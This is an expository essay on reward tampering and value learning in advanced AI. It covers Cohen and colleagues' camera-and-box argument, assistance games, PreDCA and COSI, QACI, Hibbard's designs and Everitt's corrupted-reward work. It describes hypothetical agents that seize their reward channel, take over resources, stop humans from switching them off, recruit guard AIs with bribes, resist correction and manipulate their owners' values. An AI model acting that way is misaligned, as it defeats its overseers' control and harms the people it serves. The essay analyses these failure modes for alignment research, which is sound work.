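Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne based an argument about catastrophe on this ambiguity in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen goes through the argument premise by premise in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

The argument starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the image, and a reinforcement learner receives that number as its reward. Because the box is never wrong, any failure must come from how the number is delivered, not from a badly chosen goal. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, since nobody can give it a complete program for the real world.

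Two hypotheses explain all the rewards the agent has received. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both predict the same rewards, so we cannot distinguish them from past data, just as we could not distinguish T from B by observing a thousand clean rooms. The rest of the argument depends on six assumptions.

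| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A system with a fixed routine for one narrow task |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that someone has deliberately made pessimistic about untried actions |
| It does not start out heavily biased towards the distal hypothesis | A chess program, for which "I win by checkmate" is far simpler than any hypothesis about computers on Earth |
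| Testing the hypotheses costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of the signal | An agent whose actions cannot affect anything outside a sealed room |
| A much more capable agent beats people in a contest that it is possible to win | Cohen considers this one fairly clear |

To test the hypotheses, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 a step, and the test costs 0.5 in lost reward. If the proximal hypothesis is true, a sheet that reads 1 would raise every later reward by 0.3. With a probability of $q$ for the proximal hypothesis and $N$ steps still to come, the test is worthwhile when

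$$0.3\,qN>0.5.$$

At $q=0.01$, the agent should run the test if it has at least 167 steps left. At $q=10^{-9}$, it would need about 1.7 billion steps. If it cares only about the next five steps, $q$ must exceed one third. The second, third and fourth assumptions therefore support one another. A long horizon can make up for a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis, unless the bias is enormous.

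The software passes on what the camera sees, so in the test the agent will receive the number on the paper. It will then reject the distal hypothesis and try to maximise the number in front of the camera. Holding up a sheet that reads 1 would not be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Cohen gives the same answer to a suggestion that the agent might just overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. The agent would still have to stop anyone from resetting the cell.

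In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would compete with humanity for every joule, because more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera. An agent that only maximises expected reward gains from reducing its chance of losing that reward from one in a million to one in ten million, even if this looks pointless to a person. This step relies on the fifth and sixth assumptions and on a long horizon. An agent that cannot take over has no reason to try, and Cohen expects it to avoid anything that would get it switched off. Good behaviour by a weaker agent is therefore little evidence about what a stronger one would do.

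The interviewers on Hear This Idea suggest teaching the agent during training that paper does not count. A developer could hold up sheets of paper and press a button that marks the resulting rewards as invalid. But the agent could then hypothesize that its reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original proximal one and fits the new data just as well. Cohen thinks it may be possible to add complications until the agent no longer takes the proximal hypothesis seriously, and would like others to investigate this.

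He also doesn't expect other AI systems to make good guards. A guard capable enough to help would probably meet the same assumptions and so want control of its own reward. A more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all the guards, and they would have no reason to refuse. This objection applies only to guards that maximise reward over a long period, since a guard that cared only about the next hour might have no use for the offer.

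### The extension to assistance games

In an assistance game the machine observes no reward, so it cannot find out which number arrives as reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that the problem remains, and Cohen uses inverse reinforcement learning to explain how the argument extends to this case. The machine sees a record of human actions and tries to infer their purpose. On the distal reading, the person acted to bring about effects she wanted in the world. But her actions also reliably caused a record of human-like actions to enter the machine. On the proximal reading, this was their purpose, and a machine that adopted it would take control of its own input and keep supplying such records.

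The proximal reading seems absurd to a person, and Cohen allows that a machine may be more likely to dismiss it here than in the case of the camera. But evidence against it is surprisingly hard to find. If someone pulls a cloth off the camera, she may want the machine to hear her instructions or to record her. If she switches the recorder off and goes home, that is strong evidence against the proximal reading, but the recorder does not capture it.

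Critics of the extension replied in July 2026 that people face the same situation. Everyone can learn that their eyes and ears are physical devices between them and the world, yet people still work out what others want. This shows that some learners can succeed despite the ambiguity. In Cohen's terms, people violate the third assumption, since hardly anyone seriously considers the possibility that a friend's requests exist to produce vibrations in an eardrum. The human example does not show that a machine would share this bias, or that it would try to give people what they wanted if it knew what that was.

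The same critics object that the extension ranks hypotheses about utility by a rough analogy with AIXI, which is not a solution to an assistance game. AIXI has a built-in preference for simple hypotheses, but in an assistance game the designer chooses the prior over what the human wants, and could give the proximal reading a probability of zero. The critics also find it odd to idealise the learner completely while keeping the human's signals as crude as possible. These are fair objections to the claim that a solution to the game would tamper. But a designer who wants to exclude "she wants her actions recorded" has to state that hypothesis, and every other candidate, in terms of a world model that the machine has not yet learned.

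### What does a terminal want?

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026), Cole Wyeth traces the gap to the definition of the game. He argues that work on assistance games treats the human and the machine as basic elements of the model. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the human is whatever chooses the actions in $\mathcal{A}^H$. Wyeth thinks this is reasonable if "the human" in the model really stands for a designated terminal or some other built-in channel. That leaves open what the utility function of a terminal embedded in the world would be.

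Suppose a machine takes its instructions from a keyboard in an office. Ana types on Monday, Ben types on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the machine uses a robot arm to type for itself. The human's response rule $\pi^H$ has no entry for the robot arm, because in the game only the human can produce a human action. If the machine applies the rule anyway, it will treat its own typing as evidence about what its principal wants. To prevent this, someone has to write an exception for the arm that also covers a bribed typist, a forged email and a program the machine wrote last week.

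In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (May 2026), Wyeth explains why he thinks learning the correct rule instead would be harder for a machine than learning to recognise cats in images. Whether a picture contains a cat is a fairly simple function of the pixels, but what a person wants varies with circumstances that no snapshot reveals. To learn this well, a machine probably has to act, ask questions and observe the results, which requires competence. A competent machine can also interfere with the people trying to correct it, so it may be able to resist them before it has learned how it should relate to them.

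This order of events also answers the objection that a machine clever enough to resist correction would be clever enough to know what people want. Wyeth suggests that a machine may become competent before it cares about human preferences, so it could gain the ability to resist while it was still learning whose wishes count. He describes the task as building a machine that quickly learns to share a person's preferences without damaging them in the process.

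The argument is informal, and its claim about the order of learning depends partly on how people build AI. A language model learns much about human wishes by predicting text, before it acts. Wyeth accepts that predictive systems are less likely to interfere with their training, but considers them much less useful. Critics of the extension to assistance games make a related point in favour of current practice, in which developers first train a model on a large shared body of text, then reinforce its behaviour in short episodes through a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes make it easier to judge what deserves reward, and the shared text may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. Both advantages shrink as developers give their systems longer tasks and let them keep learning during use.

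### Reward as a goal and reward as a training signal

Cohen's agent maximises reward by definition, but a trained network may not. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, holds that "reward is not the optimization target", meaning that reward shapes trained systems without becoming their goal. After each training episode, an algorithm adjusts the network to make behaviour that scored well more likely. The network never has to represent the score or have it as a goal.

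The interviewers on Hear This Idea compare this to dog breeding. Someone who always breeds from the best performer in a litter will end up with dogs that are good at the task, though none has ever had a treat or learned to want one. A system trained with the box and the camera could likewise acquire a goal that isn't about either number.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't have a fixed goal such as "reach the star", because the next game may not have a star. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent can interfere with the physical cause of that observation. Cohen doesn't mind whether one calls the observation "reward". In his vocabulary, an agent that believes its reward comes only from winning at chess is the same as one that just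 wants to win at chess. Turner's view then amounts to denying the third assumption, which Cohen expects to fail for narrow tasks but not for broad ones.

Human evolution seems to support Turner. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and clumsy optimiser. It could test an impulse only through the lives of people who had it, and sperm banks are too recent to have affected the result. A training algorithm with a world model can test a policy in imagined situations and correct it in advance. Those situations can include ones like the sperm bank, where a usual substitute for the reward no longer works.

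A comment under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* describes three ways a trained system might end up pursuing something other than reward. The rewards could stop after training, so that its old goal no longer makes sense. It could become more capable, reflect on its situation and stop caring about reward. Or it could have been pursuing a substitute all along, one that matched reward so closely that nobody noticed the difference until circumstances changed. The commenter takes the second and third possibilities less seriously than before, because developers now reward these systems on so many kinds of tasks. A goal that diverged from reward whenever conditions changed should already have hurt their performance.

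Whether Turner is right depends on how networks generalise, which nobody can yet predict confidently. Examples of trained systems tampering with their scores don't settle the question, because either a learned habit or a desire for reward could produce that behaviour. If Turner is right, we can't use the argument from the box and the camera to predict what a trained system will do. But we still wouldn't know what the system wants instead, and a system that is indifferent to its reward signal might also be indifferent to the people who send it.

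### Stable pointers to value

*Embedded Agency* (2019) puts these difficulties in a more general setting. It contrasts Alexei, who acts on a universe from outside as if he were playing a computer game, with Emmy, who is part of the universe she acts on. Most of the formal models described so far assume an agent like Alexei, whose observations arrive through a channel that nothing in the game can alter. Emmy is in the same world as everything she uses to learn about her goal, and as the person whose goal it is.

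Researchers in this area say that Emmy needs a stable pointer to value, which is a way for her goal to keep referring to the same thing in the world, such as what Ana wants, as she learns more and gains influence. The possible pointers fail in different ways.

| What the goal refers to | How Emmy could satisfy it in the wrong way |
|---|---|
| The signal that arrives | Cover the camera |
| A variable in her learned model | Control a variable for the image that her designers mistook for the floor |
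| The wishes of whoever uses the terminal | Take over the terminal |
| Ana's wishes, whatever they become | Change Ana |

If the designers know the utility function, part of the problem has a standard solution. Emmy should score every future with her current function, not the one she would have in that future. Suppose she considers rewriting her function so that a dirty floor counts as perfect. Her current function gives 0 to a future with a dirty floor, so she doesn't make the change.

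The solution is not enough if Emmy's present function is "do what Ana wants", because Emmy can then score well by talking Ana into liking dust. The function would have to refer to Ana's wishes before Emmy influenced them, which raises all the difficulties about legitimate change that Carroll and colleagues describe.

Another problem is that Emmy is smaller than the universe that contains her, so she cannot store a fully accurate model of it, and the truth may not be among the hypotheses she considers. As she improves her model, the objects in it change. An early version might have a single object called "Ana's voice", while a later one might distinguish Ana's throat, the loudspeaker of her phone and a recording of her. All three match the old object in the cases Emmy has encountered. The pointer should follow only one of them, but Emmy cannot tell which from the old model.

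### Finding a person among the programs

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, wants to build the physical world into the theory of the agent from the start. She told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that classical reinforcement learning models an agent as two channels, one for input and one for output. She said human values may not be expressible in terms of what passes through a person's own channels.

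Her alternative describes people and machines as programs that the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel define hypotheses that jointly cover physical states and the results of computations in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent works with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst one in the set, so it can reason even if none of its hypotheses is exactly true. An operation called the bridge transform then works out from a hypothesis which computations the universe is running. Roughly, a universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. By this test, a working calculator runs multiplication and a stone does not. An agent can use the same method to find itself in the world.

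Kosoy has used this framework to design machines that find their users. Her protocol PreDCA has a machine identify the person who created it, infer that person's utility function, and then pursue it. Computational superimitation, or COSI, is a more recent proposal from the same research programme. As its name suggests, the machine should aim at what a person aims at and be better at achieving it. To find a person in the machine's model in this way, a protocol has to assume several things:

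- The machine's hypotheses describe the universe well enough for it to work out which programs are running.
- A person is one of those programs, or close enough to one.
- Some formal criterion picks out the right person from everything else that is running.
- That person's program pursues goals well enough for the machine to infer a utility function from it.

If these assumptions hold, they answer Wyeth's question about the terminal. The machine's principal is a program with a particular place in the history of the universe, and the keyboard is only a source of evidence about it. Someone created the machine before it could seize the keyboard, and it can't change who that was. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the principal's identity is uninfluenceable.

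The last assumption is normative, and Mindermann and Armstrong say nobody can avoid assumptions of this kind. PreDCA looks for a simple utility function that the person's program serves much better than a random program would. This rules out the interpretation that a chess player wants to lose, as long as she plays better than someone who moves at random. It is less clear how well the method would handle a person whose habits reliably work against her own wishes.

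PreDCA's method for identifying the right person is also unfinished. It starts from precursors, which are programs whose choices could have prevented the machine from existing. The programmer is a precursor, but so are her parents and the manager who approved her budget, so the protocol needs a classifier to pick out the intended user. Kosoy said she had no concrete plan for the classifier, and that one of her main concerns was possible holes in the definition of a precursor. The framework also requires an agent never to prefer that fewer computations take place, but most people would prefer that nobody ran a simulation of someone in pain. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the framework, and every solution she knows of requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

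In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, Wyeth complains that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. Wyeth hopes that its inventors will not decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence on that basis. Kosoy replied that she does hope to see one built on COSI or a descendant of it, but only after the theory is much more developed and researchers have reduced its assumptions to a simple core and validated them extensively.

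## Replacing the live channel with a fixed record of the human

PreDCA looks for the machine's principal in the past because the machine cannot change who created it. Designers could apply the same reasoning to everything the human tells the machine, and base its goal on a record completed before it first acts. Such a machine could not give itself an easier goal by flattering, bribing or drugging anyone, because it cannot change what was recorded before it acted.

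Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proves a simple version of this for a machine that only learns. The machine watches people for a set period, recording a history $h_m$, and then reports the world model $q$ that maximises $P(h_m\mid q)\,\rho(q)$, where $\rho(q)$ is the model's prior weight. The history is complete before the machine computes anything, so a false report cannot raise the value of this expression. The machine also never predicts what people will do with its report, so it cannot choose a report for its effects.

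The simplest way for a machine that acts to use a completed record $h_0$ is to replace $P_2(U\mid h)$ in Dewey's formula with $P_2(U\mid h_0)$. The candidate utility functions then have the same weights in every future, and the machine's actions affect only the utility each candidate assigns. But this removes the machine's reason to ask questions, such as whether its owner wants tea or coffee, because no answer can change the weights.

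Designers can avoid that loss by letting the past fix a fact instead of a set of probabilities. Nobody can change the millionth digit of $\pi$, for example, but anyone can learn more about it. If the machine's goal depends on such a fact, the owner's answer tonight can still be evidence, and the machine gains nothing by dictating her answer as long as it accounts for where the answer came from. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. The designers still have to specify which fact the goal depends on.

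### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving a machine a procedure that determines its goal, instead of the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the example of defining a world's utility as how good someone would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to make such a definition precise enough for a machine to use.

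*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the construction as a mathematical model of a single human brain and an environment where the modelled person can think for a very long time with powerful resources. She then outputs a utility function, or just a score between 0 and 1 for each action the machine could take. The machine's goal is whatever she would output. Christiano believed this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

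No computer could run this calculation, so the machine has to estimate the result. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance to the person scoring plan X at 0.9, a 30% chance to her scoring it at 0.1, and a 100% chance to her scoring plan Y at 0.6. X is worth 0.66 on average, so the machine prefers it. Like Dewey's value learner, it has a reason to study people and improve its estimates. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, and using a fixed record doesn't remove that reason. It might become good at acquiring power long before it became good at predicting the outcome of a thousand years of thought.

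The construction also needs a formal description of the person. One approach is to record what she sees and does, find the shortest program that reproduces the record, and treat that program as her. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, explains why this can fail. If the universe follows a short deterministic program, the shortest description of her behaviour may consist mostly of that program. Suppose describing her brain directly takes a trillion bits, but describing the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe and her position in it takes only a million. The search would select the second description, which reproduces the record exactly but has no place to insert a new input, because the universe it describes contains only what she actually saw. Designers therefore couldn't use it to find out what she would do in a quiet room with a library.

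Something similar happens if an agent with far greater resources is simulating her. The shortest program may then describe that agent, which could match the record until the record ends and then output whatever it chose.

### Locating the record in the world

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, avoids describing a brain. It uses an actual exchange between a person and a computer, and asks how that exchange would have gone if it had begun differently:

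1. Before its main program starts, the machine generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to the user.
2. The user thinks about the file for a day and sends back another file, called the answer.
3. The main program starts. Its goal depends on the answer that the user would have sent if the question had been different.

A useful alternative is to ask for a mathematical function that scores the machine's possible actions. If a day is too short to write this function, the answer from one hypothetical day can become the question for the next, until someone marks an answer as final.

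The question is a pattern of bits on a physical disk, so the machine must find it in a model of the universe. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, set out how. They consider pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ that take a state of the world $w$ apart and put it back together:

$$g(w)=(b,\tau),\qquad f(b,\tau)=w.$$

Here $b$ is the string of bits and $\tau$ is everything else in the world. To ask a different question $b'$, the machine computes $w'=f(b',\tau)$, which is the same world with different bits on the disk. The new question must be as long as the old one, so a shorter one needs padding. The machine then uses its hypothesis about physics to work out what happens after $w'$ and looks for the user's answer.

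Many pairs of functions will extract the right bits from $w$, but most would do something useless with $b'$. Leake and Persson give more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to compute, and to altered worlds that share more of their past with the real one. They also have the machine locate two other large pieces of data, one from before the question and one from between the question and the machine's launch, to help it find the right place and time. Each answer carries a signature that people can compute but the machine cannot, for example because it requires a quantum computer and the machine has only ordinary ones.

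The machine averages the scoring functions it finds, outputs the one action with the highest expected score, and halts. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, expects that this action would build and launch a better AI. In response to the objection that nobody can compute a universe, Leake argues that people constantly guess what a friend is thinking without simulating the friend's atoms, and that a capable machine should guess at least as well, if necessary by asking people. The machine still needs confinement, because if it were free to act on its surroundings, it would take over the world for the computing power.

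The search for the data can go wrong by accident or because someone interferes. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that functions that extract a piece of data from one world would return garbage from the great majority of others, and expresses hope that the correct cases will stand out from the noise. That hope is reasonable when the errors are random. Suppose the true answer to a question has 1% of the weight and the other 99% belongs to garbage that does not parse as mathematics. Leake and Persson's scheme drops unparseable answers, so the true answer gets all the remaining weight. But if fakes written in valid mathematics make up 2% of the original total, they get two thirds of the remaining weight and the true answer gets one third.

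An earlier note on the problem, *QACI*, suggests that such fakes could come from remote aliens or from the machine itself, which could make its task easier by filling the future with question-and-answer days that are easy to find. The machine therefore has an incentive to influence the channel again, because it may be able to change which writing counts as the user's even though it cannot change what the user wrote. *QACI* proposes finding the first instance of the machine and accepting only exchanges that came before it. This works if the machine locates its own first instance correctly, which is another search of the same kind.

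Even a perfectly located record contains very little information, because on the real day the user read random characters. To predict how she would respond to a sensible question, the machine relies entirely on its model of her, and the one recorded answer barely tests that model.

### Judging later outcomes by earlier values

Hibbard uses much more data about people and asks for much less deliberation. His first machine observes the interactions of many people and learns a model of the world that includes them. A second machine then acts, and scores possible futures by consulting the people in the model. In simplified notation, its utility function is

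$$u(h_m,h_x,h')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[w_i(h_x,h')\big].$$

The first machine learned the model from the history $h_m$. A possible future $h'$ is judged by people as they are modelled at the end of $h_x$. To compute person $i$'s score $w_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, the machine gives the modelled person an interactive tour of the world at the end of $h'$ and asks her in ordinary language how good it is. The model is probabilistic, so the machine averages over her possible replies and then over all $n$ people.

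Hibbard sets $h_x=h_m$, so the people of today judge every future. If people judged their own lives instead, which means setting $h_x=h'$, a machine could operate on someone's brain so that she approves of it whether or not it helps her. Hibbard's choice gives the objective that Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, plus a procedure for computing it. Under this objective, the assistant in the dusty house cleans instead of giving soothing talks. Hibbard also fixes the list of people as it stands at the end of $h_m$, since otherwise the machine could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please.

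With this method, nobody has to translate the model's concepts into human ones, because the machine puts questions to the modelled people. But these questions are nothing like the ones in the record. People in $h_m$ talked about their work, their families and their dinner, and none of them toured a world a century away. Two models could predict every recorded conversation equally well and still make different predictions about what someone would say at the end of the tour.

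The record also does not determine how to combine different people's answers. Suppose Ana and Ben would score one plan at 0.9 and 0.3, and another at 0.5 each. The first plan has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, but the second is better under a rule, inspired by John Rawls's theory of justice, that maximises the lowest score. Hibbard prefers a compromise that counts everyone but gives extra weight to improvements for those with low scores. He argues for it partly on political grounds, and partly because a single person whom nothing could satisfy would dominate the result under the lowest-score rule.

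### People who are misled inside the calculation

A predicted person can be wrong about what she sees, just as a real person can. Hibbard's machine supplies the software that produces the tour, and the tour covers only a short period. She is like Lang and colleagues' evaluators, who judge an installation by its log. She could be very impressed by a world where everyone is comfortable today but the water supply fails next month.

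A search for high scores will find misleading plans even if the machine doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* uses the term *siren worlds* for terrible worlds that satisfy whatever criteria people use to judge them and would draw in anyone who took the time to inspect them. The idea came from Christiano's construction. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but would receive a perfect score of 1, and the best honest plan would receive 0.95. A machine that compares a thousand plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering a terrible one. With an equally reliable judge, a machine that compares ten million will encounter about ten and will almost certainly choose one of them.

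This danger is smaller if the predicted person writes down a general criterion instead of inspecting worlds that a search has selected. But the machine then looks for whatever best satisfies that criterion, so she is in the same position as a designer who writes a utility function by hand, except that she has more time to think.

More time also brings risks. Isolation and social pressure inside the simulated environment could distort people's judgment in ways that nobody outside can foresee. In a chain of QACI days, each person also depends on what the last one wrote. If each day has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious error, and later days never catch it, the chance of at least one error in a thousand days is about 63%. Some critics argue more generally that the output of such a process can only be an estimate of human values, not what people mean by the term, because people can already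 describe ways the process could fail.

The machine can also affect these predicted people without sending them anything. If they predict that it would pursue an easy goal well and a hard one badly, they may choose an output that gives it the easy one. The machine's way of making decisions has then influenced its goal, even though the calculation is fixed and no signal has entered it. Leake makes the scoring program deterministic and has it ignore all input, which rules out ordinary interference, but the people inside can still reason about the machine. They might have good reason to do so, since they are deciding what it will do.

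### Changing the record later

If the machine's goal depends only on the original record, the goal doesn't include complaints from designers who notice an error after the machine has started. The machine can treat a complaint as evidence about what the person in the record would have said, but it will ignore the complaint if its model of her predicts that she would have disagreed. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, because the prediction is about her conclusions after a thousand years, which are much harder to check than her answer next week.

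QACI's supporters see locking in the user's values at launch as an advantage. Hibbard sees it as a disadvantage, since few people today would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. In his design, the machine relearns people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, whether or not the change scores well under its current utility function.

If the assistant relearns its utility function from the owner, the record of her is no longer fixed. Suppose the assistant foresees that the owner's brother will visit and persuade her to care more about the garden than the floor. Its present function, which comes from the owner as she is today, assigns higher utility to a future with clean floors. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep the brother away, so that its next function will resemble its present one. An assistant that did not foresee its own update would not interfere in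 this way, but it would be planning with a false picture of what it will do next month. Hibbard suggests that the machine include itself in its model of the world, which he argues can remove the inconsistency.

In indirect normativity and QACI, the predicted person could also write a goal that tells the machine to heed people who live later. She would then have to specify which of their signals count and how far the machine may influence them, which is the problem the fixed record was supposed to avoid.

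### Comparisons collected in advance

Developers who train a language model against a reward model often rely on a fixed record for part of the process. If $y_i$ is the output that raters preferred in pair $i$ and $z_i$ is the other, the developers choose the reward model $R$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_i)-R(z_i))}}.$$

If the raters make all their comparisons before the language model starts training against $R$, the model cannot alter them during training. But training leads the model towards outputs unlike any the raters saw, where $R$'s scores are only extrapolations. The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of these new outputs, so the record is fixed only between rounds of collection.

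Even an accurate record that nobody can alter can leave the reward uncertain, as the household assistant example shows. Its owner kept a log last year, and every evening in it had either a clean floor and a lit button or a dirty floor and a dark button. When shown one evening of each kind, she preferred the clean, lit one 90% of the time. If the reward is a weight for a clean floor plus a weight for a lit button, the formula requires only that the two weights add up to $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The designers separately subtract 1.3 for the effort of cleaning after a party and 0.02 for the effort of taping the button down.

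| Weight on clean floor | Weight on lit button | Worth of cleaning | Worth of taping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.18 |

All three rows fit the log equally well. A common convention is to choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are those in the middle row. An assistant with these weights tapes the button after a party, though it would clean on an ordinary evening, when cleaning carries a penalty of 0.1 and is worth 2.1.

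The assistant cannot alter last year's log because it is sealed, so it has no reason to try. Sealing the log does not protect tonight's button, though, because one of the goals that fit the log is a goal about the button. A seal prevents changes to the data but does not ensure that a machine interprets the data correctly.

The log would be more useful if it included evenings when the owner leaned on the button by accident, because she could then compare a dirty floor with the button lit to a dirty floor with the button unlit. If she chose each half the time, the weight on the button would have to be zero, and the assistant would clean after parties too. However, the log contains the owner's own entries about the floor, so the assistant can't use it to distinguish a clean floor from one she would record as clean, unless someone has corrected a wrong entry. If nobody noticed such an error before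 the log closed, someone would have to reopen it to add the correction, and by then the assistant would be at work in the house.

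## Keeping a live channel while removing the incentive to influence it

If the owner wants to correct her assistant while it works in the house, the feedback channel has to stay open, and the assistant may be able to influence it. Several designs change the assistant's objective or training so that it has no incentive to do so. Each relies on an assumption about the human, the signal or the agent's model of them.

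### Reward as evidence about utility

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that uses the reward only as evidence of what a person wants. After the agent acts, the world is in some state $s$. The person, whose true utility function is $u^*$, observes $s$ and sends the reward $u^*(s)$. If the agent has tampered with its sensor, it may receive a different reward $r$.

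The agent makes two predictions about the reward in each state. $P(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive $r$, including the effect of any tampering. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that an honest sensor would report $r$, which follows from the probability $C(u)$ of each candidate utility function:

$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u).$$

The agent may take an action only if these two predictions agree for every reward, in every state that the action could lead to.

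Suppose a chess-playing agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the utility function "avoid losing", which scores a lost game at −1, and 1/3 to "lose", which scores it at 1. Both score an undecided game at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. A reward of 1 for a lost game fits only "lose", so the agent would then be certain that losing was the goal, and it values this plan at 1. The rule forbids the plan because the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1, while its probabilities for the two utility functions imply only a 1/3 chance of that reward for a lost game. Losing without changing the sensor is allowed but has an expected value of $1/3-2/3=-1/3$, so the agent leaves the game undecided.

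Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of any permitted action $a$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reward does not appear in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The rule also guarantees Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, so the agent can still learn from a particular reward. Without the rule, the agent would value every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

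A toy experiment used 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward. For the agent with the rule, usually only states with an accurate sensor passed the test.

The rule requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is honest. Designers can arrange this by choosing $C$ to match the agent's predictions in a few states where they are sure of the sensor. Two well-chosen states were enough for the ten utility functions in the experiment. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much disagreement the method can tolerate, which matters for the household assistant. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.95 to B, the candidate that values only a lit button. When the floor is dirty, its candidates predict a lit button with probability 0.95, and taping the button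 down makes a lit button certain. The exact rule forbids taping, although a plain value learner with the same beliefs would do it. But a real agent's estimates never match exactly, so designers would have to allow some disagreement, and allowing 0.05 would permit taping.

The rule also compares only probabilities, so if the chess player thought its two candidates equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test, and the player would learn the opposite of the truth. The player has no incentive to install such a sensor, and Everitt and Hutter assume that agents do not tamper by accident. Their theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it does not rule out tampering by anyone else.

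### What a corrupted signal can still teach

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) allows the reward signal to be wrong even when the agent hasn't tampered with it. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it always observes a reward of 1 there, whatever the true reward.

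If the observed reward can be corrupted in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. For any true reward function $R$ with values between 0 and 1, some corruption function makes $1-R$ produce the same observations as $R$, so the agent behaves identically in both worlds. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half of the largest possible. For example, the robot could leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but it would have no more reason to trust the reward it observes for baking.

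Treating the reward as evidence is also not enough. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that maximises expected true reward and knows that only a few states are corrupt. If $n$ states might be corrupt, its average regret can still reach $1-1/n$ per step, or 0.99 when $n=100$. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never receives evidence against an inflated report.

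Decoupled feedback removes this limitation by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and every reward is 0 or 1.

| Feedback | Heard in state 1 | Heard in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

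With decoupled feedback, any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states were corrupt. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every state's true reward as long as it can hear about each one from either a state known to be safe or more than $2q$ states. With $q=3$, reports from seven states are enough, because at least four of them are correct. To hear about one state from another, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower.

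This majority vote works only if errors depend on where the agent is when it hears a report. If the person in the kitchen wrongly believes the robot needs a shower, she will say so in every room, and the majority will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues intend their condition for faulty sensors, and say that irrational or mistaken people probably require different assumptions.

Everitt and colleagues also use their model to answer the claim that a robot in an assistance game has no reason to corrupt the human's signals, since it uses them only as evidence. In their example, the evidence itself misleads the robot. Whenever the robot lets the human influence which of two rooms they end up in, its camera in room 2 shows her choosing room 2. She may prefer that room and manage to stay there half the time, or she may be trying to reach room 1 and succeeding half the time, while the camera misreports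 her action. Both explanations predict the same observations, and her actions in room 1 have no effect that could show which is right. A robot that thinks a working camera more likely will stay in room 2 forever, which is the worst outcome if the camera is faulty. They add that such an example has to be more contrived than one for an ordinary reinforcement learner, so assistance games may be less vulnerable.

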